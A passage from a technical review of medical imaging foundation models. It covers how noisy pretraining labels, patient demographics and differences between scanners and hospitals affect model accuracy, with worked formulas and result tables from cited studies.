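Chen and colleagues also compared ways of adapting the encoders. LoRA narrowed the gap between clean and noisy encoders, and full fine-tuning narrowed it further. After full fine-tuning, little gap remained for the smaller network, ResNet-50, but a clear one remained for the larger network, a vision transformer. In *BA-LoRA*, Chang, Chang and Wu (2026) argue that LoRA can make catastrophic inheritance worse in language models. Both findings can hold if LoRA removes more of the damage than freezing the encoder does, but less than full fine-tuning.

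However, full fine-tuning has a drawback, as the supplement to *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks* (2026) shows. The researchers adapted ResNet-50 encoders to recognise 345 kinds of object in sketches, then tested them on four kinds of picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test pictures | Frozen, clean labels | Frozen, 20% wrong labels | Fully fine-tuned, clean labels | Fully fine-tuned, 20% wrong labels |
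|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 56.5 | 55.0 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Clip art | 35.2 | 32.1 | 40.6 | 39.6 |
| Paintings | 33.8 | 31.4 | 25.1 | 25.0 |
| Photographs | 48.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |

On photographs, the wrong labels lowered the frozen encoder's score by about 3 points but did not lower the fully fine-tuned encoder's. However, full fine-tuning itself lowered the score by about 18 points, presumably because training on sketches overwrote much of what the encoder had learned from photographs. The comparison is rough, since the frozen encoders had a small extra network on top and the training settings differed. Still, it suggests that a developer who fully fine-tunes on images from one scanner could remove an inherited flaw but end up with a model that does worse on other scanners.

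### Changes in the embeddings

To find out why noise has this effect, Chen and colleagues examined the spectrum of the embeddings. Put the embeddings of many images in a table, with one row per image. A calculation called singular value decomposition finds the direction in which the embeddings are most spread out, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction $i$ has a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures its strength. If $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ is the direction's share of the total, the two measures they used are

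$$\text{SVE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad \text{LSVR} = -\ln p_1$$

SVE (singular value entropy) is high when the strength is spread over many directions. Despite its name, LSVR (largest singular value ratio) is high when the strongest direction has a small share. For example, singular values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an SVE of 0.94 and an LSVR of 0.36, while values of 4, 2, 2 and 2 give 1.33 and 0.92.

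Both measures rose with the noise. Chen and colleagues think that the network uses extra directions to memorise the wrong labels. A new classifier can use a few of these extra directions, which could explain the small gain on familiar tasks. The strongest directions, which the researchers expect to transfer best to unfamiliar images, lose some of their share. The measurements fit this explanation, but they are correlations across a handful of noise levels.

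A rival explanation is that noise does harm by changing where the strongest directions point. According to *Stabilizing Feature Geometry in Noisy Pretrained Models for Robust Downstream Tasks*, even mild noise clearly rotates these directions while hardly changing their strength. Rotation alone can't hurt a linear classifier. If a rotation $R$ turns every embedding $z$ into $Rz$, replacing the classifier's weights $w$ with $Rw$ gives the same scores, because $(Rw) \cdot (Rz) = w \cdot z$. The harm would have to come from a change in what the strong directions represent. Two networks trained on the same clean labels from different random starts will also differ in their directions, so the rotation caused by noise should be compared with that difference.

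### The medical study

Sun, Han and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to medicine in *From Pretraining to Pathology*, a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They pretrained encoders on ImageNet with 0 to 30% wrong labels, froze them and trained linear classifiers on three medical collections: Camelyon17 (lymph-node tissue), HAM10000 (skin lesions) and NIH ChestX-ray. In this part of the study, the wrong labels were on photographs of everyday things such as dogs and cars, and only the final tasks were medical.

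*Beyond the Failures* (Tizhoosh, 2025), a critical commentary on pathology foundation models, summarises the results, in which even 5% noise made the classifiers less robust on all three collections, although accuracy on familiar images could stay high.

To explain the loss, Sun and colleagues measured the shape of each embedding entry's distribution. Take one entry, with value $x_i$ for image $i$, and standardise it as $t_i = (x_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$. For a large number of images $M$,

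$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i t_i^4 - 3$$

Both are zero for a bell curve and large for an entry that stays near one value for most images but jumps for a few. If an entry acts as a detector that is 1 for a share $p$ of the images and 0 for the rest, its kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$. This is 95 when $p$ is 1%, 45 when $p$ is 2%, and only 5 when $p$ is 10%. An entry that picks out a rare type of cell would therefore have high kurtosis.

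Skewness and kurtosis both fell as noise rose, in the embeddings and in the logits, the classifier's raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Tizhoosh reports that on Camelyon17, mean skewness fell from 6.00 to 3.61 and mean kurtosis from 110.02 to 57.28 at the highest noise level. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a flattening of the embedding that loses the fine distinctions pathology depends on.

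That may be right, but kurtosis also depends on how the embedding's axes are oriented. If two independent entries have the same spread and a kurtosis of 110, rotating that pair of axes by 45 degrees gives two new entries with a kurtosis of 55. This drop is close to the one on Camelyon17, yet a linear classifier could do exactly as well after the rotation as before. Noise does seem to rotate embeddings, so some of the drop on Camelyon17 may not come from lost detail. Low kurtosis is therefore better treated as a warning sign than as the cause of the errors.

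Tizhoosh goes further, concluding that standard transfer learning cannot fix inherited noise and that this noise is one reason pathology foundation models perform poorly. The first claim is too strong, because little difference remained in ResNet-50 after full fine-tuning. The second doesn't follow for encoders like UNI, which learned without labels. Chen and colleagues suggest their analysis could extend to such encoders, because self-supervised learning uses parts of the data as labels, but they tested only pretraining with labels or captions.

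### Repairs for a noisy encoder

Sun and colleagues designed their repair for developers who cannot retrain the foundation model. It leaves the encoder unchanged and adds two terms to the loss that training tries to minimise, one to raise skewness and one to raise kurtosis. *From Pretraining to Pathology* reports consistent gains in robustness and accuracy on images from other sources, at various noise levels and with PLIP. Tizhoosh says the gain over an ordinary linear classifier is often 3 to 7%. The PLIP result is encouraging because the noise in PLIP's training captions is real. But nobody has a version of PLIP trained on corrected captions, so it is unclear from this result how much harm the original captions did.

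Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed their own repair, NMTune, which passes the frozen embeddings through a small trained network and adds three terms to the loss. The first keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, the second discourages their entries from duplicating each other, and the third strengthens their leading direction. With a CLIP model trained on two billion captioned web images, NMTune raised accuracy on unfamiliar pictures from 66.9% to 70.5%. Most of the gain came from the small network, which reached 69.5% without the extra terms.

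A repair that works by undoing the effects of label noise should help an encoder pretrained on noisy labels more than one pretrained on clean labels. Under full fine-tuning, the method in *Stabilizing Feature Geometry* helped both about equally, raising average accuracy by 2.8 points with clean pretraining labels and by 2.9 points when 20% were wrong. The method is useful for training, but this gain is poor evidence that it removed inherited damage. The evidence for NMTune is better because it narrowed the gap between clean and noisy encoders on unfamiliar images.

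### When wrong labels did no visible harm

Jaus, Marinov and colleagues (2025), in *Good Enough?*, found much less cause for concern when they studied organ outlining on CT scans. They took four collections of 100 to 5,200 scans and replaced the original outlines with ones drawn by seven AI models. MedSAM drew the worst outlines, with an average Dice score against the originals of 39.4% on the largest collection, compared with 90.6% for the best model. The researchers pretrained a network on each version and fine-tuned it on one of two other collections with good outlines.

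After fine-tuning, the quality of the pretraining outlines made no consistent difference. Networks pretrained on MedSAM's poor outlines did about as well as those pretrained on far better ones, and significantly better than networks with no pretraining. Doubling the training time of the networks with no pretraining didn't help them, so the advantage came from the extra scans. Without fine-tuning, label quality mattered a lot. Jaus and colleagues suggest that the network learns general structure during pretraining and detail during fine-tuning.

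This contradicts the medical study less than it seems to. Jaus and colleagues fine-tuned the networks, while Sun and colleagues froze them. A sloppy outline of a liver is also mostly in the right place, whereas a random label is usually completely wrong. And the test scans came from the same collections as the fine-tuning scans, so the experiment didn't include unfamiliar images, where Chen and colleagues found the damage. A developer who plans to fine-tune on good labels can probably tolerate mediocre pretraining labels, but should still test the result on scans from another hospital.

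### Sex and race in chest X-ray embeddings

The best-known study of patient groups is *Risk of Bias in Chest X-ray Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It compared Google's CXR foundation model with a reference model on CheXpert, a collection of 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 patients. The reference model was a smaller network that had learned from ordinary photographs before the researchers fine-tuned it on 76,205 of these X-rays. Google offered its model only through an interface that returned embeddings, so developers had to use it as a frozen encoder.

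The researchers took 1,000 Asian, 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients from the test set and found the directions in which each model's embeddings varied most. They resampled the test data to correct for differences in age and disease prevalence. They then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to check whether the groups differed along each direction.

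The first three directions mainly separated healthy patients from those with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). In the foundation model, they also separated patients by sex or race in ten of twelve comparisons. In the reference model, they did so in four of twelve, all by race.

Even a small difference in the embeddings can count as significant here. With 1,000 patients in each group, a gap of about 6 percentage points between the distributions is enough, before any correction for multiple tests. A significant difference also doesn't necessarily cause errors. Men's and women's chests look different on an X-ray, and that difference is worth recording in an encoder meant for many tasks.

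The journal version of the study, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, therefore added results for diagnosis. Classifiers built on the foundation model did 6.8 to 7.8% worse than their average across all groups at recognising X-rays with no abnormality in women, and 10.7 to 11.6% worse at detecting a pleural effusion in Black patients.

These losses are serious, but the comparison with the reference model cannot show what caused them. The two models differed in design, in pretraining data and in how they were adapted, and only the reference model's encoder had trained on X-rays from CheXpert. A fairer comparison would have fine-tuned both encoders on the same X-rays, which Google's interface didn't allow. Glocker and colleagues make the related complaint that, without the weights, nobody outside the company could try to remove the bias by retraining the model.

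### Later studies of patient groups

In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (2023), Khan and colleagues found that balancing the patient groups in the fine-tuning data removed only part of the disparity. By contrast, Wang and Russakovsky nearly closed the gap for eye bags by changing the proportion of women in the data. The foundation model may not be the cause of the remaining disparity, because balancing the number of patients doesn't balance the quality of their labels, the severity of their disease or the equipment that took their images.

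*FairMedFM* (2024), a much broader benchmark, covered 20 foundation models and 17 datasets. Bias was widespread, and existing methods for reducing it had limited success. Disparities on the same dataset tended to be consistent whichever foundation model the researchers used. This suggests that the bias comes from the datasets rather than the individual models, although the models could also share a flaw because they learned from similar images.

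More recent research has focused on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Some can diagnose an X-ray without fine-tuning, by comparing its embedding with that of a phrase such as "pleural effusion". Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested such models on chest X-rays from five collections around the world. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than board-certified radiologists did, and their miss rates were even higher for groups such as Black women.

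This is better evidence against the foundation model than the earlier studies provide. No fine-tuning took place, so fine-tuning data cannot explain the gap. The comparison with radiologists helps rule out a set of unusually difficult X-rays, which should be harder for radiologists too. Apart from a poor embedding, the text in the pretraining data may already reflect missed diagnoses, or the model may rank patients equally well within every group but give one group lower scores overall, so that a single decision threshold misses more patients in that group.

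In *AdFair-CLIP*, Yi, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to remove the bias during pretraining, again for chest X-rays. They use adversarial training, which generally means that a second network learns to predict a patient's race or sex from the embedding while the encoder learns to prevent it. Hiding these attributes doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. If a disease looks different in men and women, an encoder that hides sex may also discard information needed for the diagnosis. Evaluating the method therefore requires comparing sensitivity and specificity in each group before and after debiasing.

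### Other causes of an accuracy gap

Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both women and men. For men, the test labels are all correct. For women, one in ten of the patients labelled as diseased is healthy, perhaps because software misread their reports. Among the women labelled as diseased, the model flags 90% of those who have the disease and 10% of those who don't, so its measured sensitivity for women is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A study using these labels would report an 8-point gap in sensitivity between men and women, even though the model is equally accurate for both.

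Prevalence can have a similar effect. As with the abscess alarms, precision is lower where the disease is rarer, even at the same sensitivity and specificity. F1 is lower too. A study that compares groups by precision or F1 can therefore report a disparity that comes entirely from how common the disease is. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend on prevalence in this way, but they do depend on severity. If one group tends to reach hospital later, its disease will be more advanced and easier to see.

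The fine-tuning data can also create a real gap in accuracy. If few of the diseased patients are women, the classifier may learn signs of disease that are clearer in men, however good the embedding is. Unlike the gap in the label example, this one would harm patients. A developer could fix it without changing the foundation model.

### How to isolate the foundation model's share

Write $G(E)$ for the gap in sensitivity between two patient groups when the clinical model uses encoder $E$. To find out what the encoder contributes, a researcher can build the same clinical model on two encoders and calculate

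$$G(E_1) - G(E_2)$$

A comparison of two encoders has to use the same fine-tuning data, adaptation method, test patients and rule for setting the threshold. Test-label errors and differences in severity then affect the gap between patient groups in much the same way with each encoder, so they largely cancel out. If sensitivity is 6 points lower for women with one encoder and 5 points lower with the other, the choice of encoder accounts for 1 point.

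A flaw that both encoders share also cancels out when they are compared. To detect it, researchers need an encoder they know is free of the flaw, and they usually have to pretrain one themselves. For this reason, the experiments on wrong labels are much cleaner than those on patient groups. Chen and colleagues changed the labels themselves, so they knew exactly which ones were wrong. In *Lost in Distortion*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to image quality. They pretrained networks on brain scans of different quality, then fine-tuned them to predict a patient's age.

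*GreenRFM* (2026) describes an experiment with more realistic label errors, using CT scans labelled positive, negative or uncertain. In one condition, the researchers flip a share of the definite labels. In others, they turn uncertain labels into negatives, positives or a random mix. They test every resulting model on clean labels. Uncertain labels matter because radiologists often write that they cannot rule something out, and software has to turn that into a label.

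An equivalent experiment for patient groups would pretrain the same network on collections that differ only in, say, the proportion of women, then fine-tune and test every copy on the same patients. Each collection would need several runs from different random starts, because two runs on identical data can also produce different accuracy gaps between groups. Pretraining is expensive, but networks smaller than commercial ones could show whether the effect exists.

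The test set also has to be large. With 100 diseased patients in each group and a sensitivity of around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take roughly 12,000 diseased patients per group. Comparing two encoders on the same patients takes fewer patients, because those who are hard to diagnose with one encoder are often hard to diagnose with the other, so much of the chance variation cancels out.

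## How equipment and protocols change an image, and what that costs a model

The same model can give different results at two hospitals because their equipment differs. The physics of how devices alter an image is well understood, but the resulting loss of accuracy is harder to measure because hospitals with different equipment usually have different patients too.

### X-ray

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the body, and a detector measures what comes out the other side. If $N_0$ photons set out towards one pixel, the number that arrive is about

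$$N = N_0\, e^{-\int \mu\, dx}$$

where $\mu$ is how strongly the tissue at each point along the path weakens the beam. A higher tube voltage lowers $\mu$, more so for bone than for soft tissue, so ribs stand out less. The dose sets $N_0$ and therefore the noise. Photon counts vary randomly by about $\sqrt{N}$, so a pixel that receives 10,000 photons has a noise of 1%, and a quarter of the dose doubles that to 2%. Detectors also differ in pixel size and blur.

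The manufacturer's software then brightens the lungs, sharpens edges and compresses the range of greys. Its formulas are usually secret, so two machines can produce visibly different pictures of the same chest.

### CT

A CT scanner measures the beam from many angles and computes $\mu$ for each small block of the body. It reports the result in Hounsfield units:

$$\text{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}} - \mu_{\text{air}}}$$

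Every properly calibrated CT scanner gives water a value of 0 Hounsfield units and air a value of −1000, and hospitals check this by scanning a container of water. A model can therefore learn that lung is around −850 and expect a similar value on other scanners. Calibration doesn't make every value consistent, though, because bone and injected contrast dye still change value with the tube voltage.

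Scans that use the same units can also differ in sharpness. Thick slices blend neighbouring tissues. A 3 mm nodule with a value of 40 still measures 40 in a 1 mm slice, but averages −316 in a 5 mm slice that also contains 2 mm of lung. Sharpness also depends on the reconstruction kernel, a filter applied when the scanner computes the image. A sharp kernel shows fine edges and more noise, while a soft kernel smooths out both.

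In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) isolated the kernel's effect by comparing soft and sharp reconstructions of the same raw scans. A lung-nodule detector measured 155 nodules in both versions, and the diameters differed by 0.27 mm on average. These differences moved eight nodules (5.2%) across the 6 or 8 mm limits that doctors use to decide on follow-up. In a larger set, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm crossed a limit. The detector's confidence that a nodule was present hardly changed.

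Simulated noise had the opposite effect, lowering the detector's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, without changing their measured size. The detector still rarely missed a nodule. A simulated kernel change shifted diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times the effect of the real change, so simulated equipment changes can mislead. These results come from one detector and mostly solid nodules.

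### MRI

An MRI scanner excites hydrogen nuclei with radio pulses and records the signal they give off. In a basic spin-echo sequence, the brightness of a tissue is

$$S = k\,\rho\,\left(1 - e^{-TR/T_1}\right)e^{-TE/T_2}$$

The tissue determines $\rho$ (its density of hydrogen nuclei) and the relaxation times $T_1$ and $T_2$. The operator chooses $TR$, the time between pulses, and $TE$, the delay before the measurement. The factor $k$ depends on the machine's amplification and has no standard value, so the same tissue might give a signal of 300 on one scanner and 900 on another.

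Rescaling each image to the same mean and spread removes $k$, but not the effect of the sequence. For example, two tissues with equal $\rho$, roughly like white and grey matter in the brain, might have $T_1$ values of 600 and 1,000 milliseconds and $T_2$ values of 80 and 100. With $k\rho$ taken as 1, their signals are 0.47 and 0.34 at a $TR$ of 500 and a $TE$ of 15, but 0.29 and 0.36 at a $TR$ of 4,000 and a $TE$ of 100. The first tissue goes from brighter to darker than the second, and no adjustment of overall brightness and contrast can restore the order without inverting the whole picture.

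The receiving coil adds another distortion because it picks up nearby tissue more strongly, so $k$ varies across the image. A 3-tesla magnet gives roughly twice the signal of a 1.5-tesla one and lengthens $T_1$, which changes contrast even if the operator keeps $TR$ and $TE$ the same.

### Slide scanners and stains

In a slide scanner, light passes through dyed tissue to a colour sensor. For each colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue), the sensor receives about

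$$I_c = L_c\, e^{-(h\,a_c + e\,b_c)}$$

In the bracket, $h$ and $e$ are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ are how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. A longer staining bath, a fresh batch of dye or a thicker section can change these amounts. The image also depends on the scanner's lamp colour $L_c$, sensor response, lens focus and sharpness, and pixel size. Most scanners then compress the file, typically with JPEG, which discards fine detail and can leave faint blocks eight pixels wide.

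Rescanning a glass slide on a different scanner changes the image but not the stain. Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) did this in *Mind the Gap* with 44 skin tumours from dogs and five scanners, whose resolutions ranged from 0.22 to 0.26 micrometres per pixel. A nucleus 10 micrometres across is about 45 pixels wide at the finest resolution and 38 at the coarsest.

Wilm and colleagues trained a network to outline tumours on images from one scanner, the Aperio CS2. On nine test samples, the network did worst on the scanner it had trained on. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.76 on the CS2 and between 0.78 and 0.84 on the other four scanners. The researchers suspect that the other scanners' colours, contrast or sharpness make tumours easier to separate from normal skin. Nine samples are few, but the result suggests that a change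 of scanner does not always do harm.

### Acquisition shift and prevalence shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use causal diagrams to separate a change of equipment from a change of patients. The diagram here follows their approach, with the hospital added:

```
hospital H ----> disease Y ----> anatomy Z ----> image X
    |                                               ^
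    |                                               |
    +---------> scanner and protocol S -------------+
```

The disease alters the anatomy, and the scanner turns the anatomy into an image. At any one hospital, the probabilities multiply along the upper path:

$$P(X, Z, Y) = P(Y)\,P(Z \mid Y)\,P(X \mid Z)$$

In an acquisition shift, only the last factor changes, so $P_{\text{old}}(X \mid Z) \neq P_{\text{new}}(X \mid Z)$. In a prevalence shift, only the first changes, so $P_{\text{old}}(Y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(Y)$. The middle factor can change too, if patients at one hospital arrive with more advanced disease. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) omits $Z$, so a new scanner and a different form of the disease both count as a change in $P(X \mid Y)$. Keeping $Z$ is useful because it separates these two problems, and only the first would go away if the hospital brought back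 its old scanner.

A prevalence shift has a simple correction if the model is well calibrated and the new prevalence is known. The correction multiplies the predicted odds by the new odds of disease in the population and divides by the old odds. For a model developed on data in which half the patients had the disease, a prediction of 50% becomes 2% in a clinic where one patient in 50 has it. Applying this correction after a change of scanner could make the predictions worse, because the disease is as common as before.

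### Why the two look alike without labels

A hospital that has just installed a model has plenty of images but no confirmed diagnoses to go with them. It can observe only

$$P(X) = \sum_y P(y)\,P(X \mid y)$$

and a change in either factor changes the sum. Suppose a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% screens patients of whom 10% have the disease. It flags 18% of them. One month the share rises to 26%. The disease may have become twice as common, in which case the model works as well as before and 69% of its alarms are true. Or a new scanner may have lowered its specificity to 81%, and only 35% are true. The count of alarms is the same in both cases.

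Embeddings contain more information than the final score, and a new scanner usually shifts them in ways that no mix of earlier healthy and diseased images would reproduce. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a test based on this. The test estimates disease prevalence in the new data from the model's outputs, resamples a labelled reference set to match, and checks whether the embeddings still differ. If they do, the images themselves have changed.

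With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, Roschewitz and colleagues' test correctly identified an average of 89% of acquisition shifts on X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs. A test that used only the model's outputs detected 25% of scanner changes in 250 mammography exams. But their test can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, such as more women, because both alter the embeddings.

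Comparing hospitals doesn't solve this, because the hospital affects both the disease and the scanner in the diagram. A cancer centre and a village clinic have different patients and buy different machines. Even within one hospital, the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed with portable equipment. A difference in accuracy between two hospitals could come from their patients, their equipment, or the way each one labels its images.

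### Dividing cells on three slide scanners

The experiments that first measured the cost used conventional networks trained for one task, so they don't show how sensitive foundation models are. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021), the task was to find mitotic figures, cells caught in the act of dividing, which pathologists count to grade breast cancer. All the tissue came from one Dutch hospital with the same standard stain. The 200 tumours went to four scanners, 50 to each, and experts marked the dividing cells for three of them. Aubreville trained a standard object detector on one scanner at a time, tested it on ten images from each, and repeated the training five times. These are the average F1 scores:

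| Training scanner | Tested on Hamamatsu XR | Tested on Aperio CS2 | Tested on Hamamatsu S360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamamatsu XR | 0.578 | 0.138 | 0.190 |
| Aperio CS2 | 0.390 | 0.751 | 0.433 |
| Hamamatsu S360 | 0.432 | 0.574 | 0.721 |

The average score was 0.683 on the training scanner and 0.359 on a different one. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure as 0.325, but its main text gives 0.359, which matches the average of the six results in the table.) Sharing a manufacturer didn't help, as the detector trained on one Hamamatsu scanner scored 0.190 on the other.

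Each scanner's images came from different patients, and F1 depends on how common dividing cells are, so comparisons along a row mix the effect of the scanner with that of the patients. Comparisons down a column are fairer because the test images stay the same. F1 still drops by between 0.15 and 0.61 in every case. Some of that drop may come from a decision threshold that no longer suited the new images rather than from an inability to recognise the cells, and F1 alone can't distinguish the two. The detectors were probably also more fragile than a commercial product, since they had 40 cases per scanner for training and validation.

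Training on an older collection from two sources raised the average on the three scanners to 0.523, so variety helped, but not as much as training on images from the scanner itself.

Aubreville also trained a classifier to recognise the scanner from the detector's internal features. Its error rate was below 9%, but how easily it distinguished two scanners was almost unrelated to the detector's F1 score (correlation 0.039). There were few scanner pairs to compare, but the result suggests that how easily the scanner can be identified from a model's features is a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model will lose.

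More recent results show smaller effects. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) scanned the same prostate slides on three machines and compared the cancer grades that each model assigned. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises larger disagreements more. A task-specific model averaged 0.956 between scanners, slightly above models built on the foundation models UNI (0.905) and Virchow2 (0.929). Most disagreements were by a single grade. Scanner changes should affect whole-slide grading less than single-cell detection, since errors on a few tiles can average out.

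### CT, X-ray and MRI compared

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, ran the same kind of test on seven public datasets (four of CT scans, two of MRI and one of chest X-rays). They divided each dataset into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on one group, and tested it on new patients from both. Doing this in both directions gave fourteen settings, each repeated ten times. In eleven of the fourteen, AUC was lower on the group that the network had not been trained on.

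| Type of image | Settings | Average change in AUC | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 8 | −0.02 | −0.056 |
| X-ray | 2 | −0.067 | −0.116 |
| MRI | 4 | −0.097 | −0.286 |

The order matches what physics predicts, but the evidence for it is weak. The largest MRI loss came from a network for detecting prostate tumours, whose score fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about the same as guessing. Without that result, the average MRI change is −0.034, a smaller loss than for X-ray. The paper is also inconsistent about which network failed. In the main table it is the one trained on Siemens scans, but the appendix describes that network as the one that transferred well. The X-ray figure comes from a single Brazilian hospital. Each manufacturer's scanners were also used on different patients, so part of any loss may be due to the patients rather than the scanner.

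Guo and colleagues attribute CT's stability to its more standardised acquisition. The researchers rescaled every image to a common mean and spread, which discards the absolute values, so Hounsfield units can't be the direct reason. The rescaling preserves the relative brightness of the tissues, which stays largely constant between CT scanners but depends on the sequence in MRI. A CT model that keeps the original units might be even more stable, but the experiment didn't test that.

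*TriALS* (2026), a CT benchmark for outlining liver lesions, found no significant difference in the accuracy of the outlines between scans from Egypt, China and a third site, even though the scans differed clearly in noise and resolution. However, the comparison used the overall scores of only six or seven competing teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy.

### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

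The best-known warning about differences between hospitals is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

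A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Most of its apparent skill came from telling the two hospitals apart. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, while ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861. On the log-odds scale used in the two-scanner example, a Mount Sinai image starts 3.8 higher than an NIH image, so its odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high.

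The network could have used this information. A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But cropping out the markers would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

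To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, AUC was 0.739 on images from those two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is the strongest part of the study, because the hospitals and their equipment stayed the same and only the link between hospital and disease changed.

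The study doesn't show that scanners were responsible, since the hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. Mount Sinai's labelling software marked pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the results there are uncertain. The pooled network still did better in Indiana than networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, but the 0.931 overstated how well it would work there.

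Mount Sinai's wards used portable Konica Minolta machines, while its emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. A neural network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model for one hospital could use differences between the machines' images to predict pneumonia. The researchers noticed the difference between the machines only when they looked through the images.

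### What later studies confirmed and corrected

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) found a more extreme case in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their networks could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00, but detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. When the researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on age, sex, recent falls and similar traits, the fracture AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched hospital variables such as scanner and department, it fell to 0.52, or chance, so the model had apparently learned almost nothing about fractures themselves. Shrinking each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels may have erased the fracture lines. This failure isn't inevitable, since another team's fracture detector kept an AUC of 0.99 in a similar test, though with fewer variables matched.

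Models trained on chest X-rays from Stanford did much better at other hospitals than the 2018 results had suggested. *CheXpedition* (2020) found that such models worked on another institution's images without further training. In *CheXternal* (2021), Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues tested eight of them on 420 NIH images. None did significantly worse than radiologists, and five did significantly better. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better datasets explain the improvement.

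But Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, again found large losses in performance. They trained seven network designs on each of four public collections and tested them on the other three. One design had an AUC of 0.944 on the Spanish collection it was trained on, 0.814 on NIH images and 0.646 on Stanford's. A classifier could also tell which collection an image came from with near-perfect accuracy. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found this kind of bias in large, carefully curated X-ray collections.

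The two studies disagree most directly about models trained on Stanford images and tested on NIH images, where Rafferty and Rajan's networks had AUCs of only 0.475 to 0.613. The scanners can't explain the disagreement, because the images came from the same two institutions in both studies. Rafferty and Rajan had cut the Stanford collection from 224,316 images to 14,180 to balance it, and they tested their networks against the original automatic labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested competition entries on images that an earlier study had relabelled. Training data and labels can evidently matter as much as the change of hospital.

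*CheXternal* also tested the same eight models on photographs of X-rays, keeping the patients the same. A physician used a phone to photograph 668 of the Stanford X-rays on a computer monitor. All eight models did worse on the photographs than on the originals. Their average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the diagnoses perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance, fell from 0.570 to 0.534. Three models were now significantly worse than radiologists reading the originals.

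## Hospital and scanner traces in pathology foundation models

Aubreville's detectors learned from about 40 cases per scanner. A pathology foundation model may learn from a million slides, which might make its embeddings depend much less on where a slide came from. Researchers test this by checking which tiles an encoder places close together. If a tumour tile is closer to healthy tissue from the same hospital than to similar tumours from elsewhere, the hospital has too much influence on the embedding.

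Most of these tests compare hospitals rather than scanners. A hospital's trace can also come from its staining, surgical technique or laboratory protocols, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026).

### The robustness index

Take a tumour tile from hospital A and find the ten tiles with the most similar embeddings. Suppose they are these:

| Neighbouring tiles | Same tissue class? | Same hospital? | Number |
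|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | yes | yes | 4 |
| Tumour, hospital B | yes | no | 3 |
| Healthy, hospital A | no | yes | 2 |
| Healthy, hospital B | no | no | 1 |

The four tumour tiles from hospital A could be close because of the tissue or because of the hospital. The healthy tile from hospital B matches on neither. Only the other five tiles help to separate the two influences, and the robustness index is the share of them that match on tissue. Over a whole dataset,

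$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

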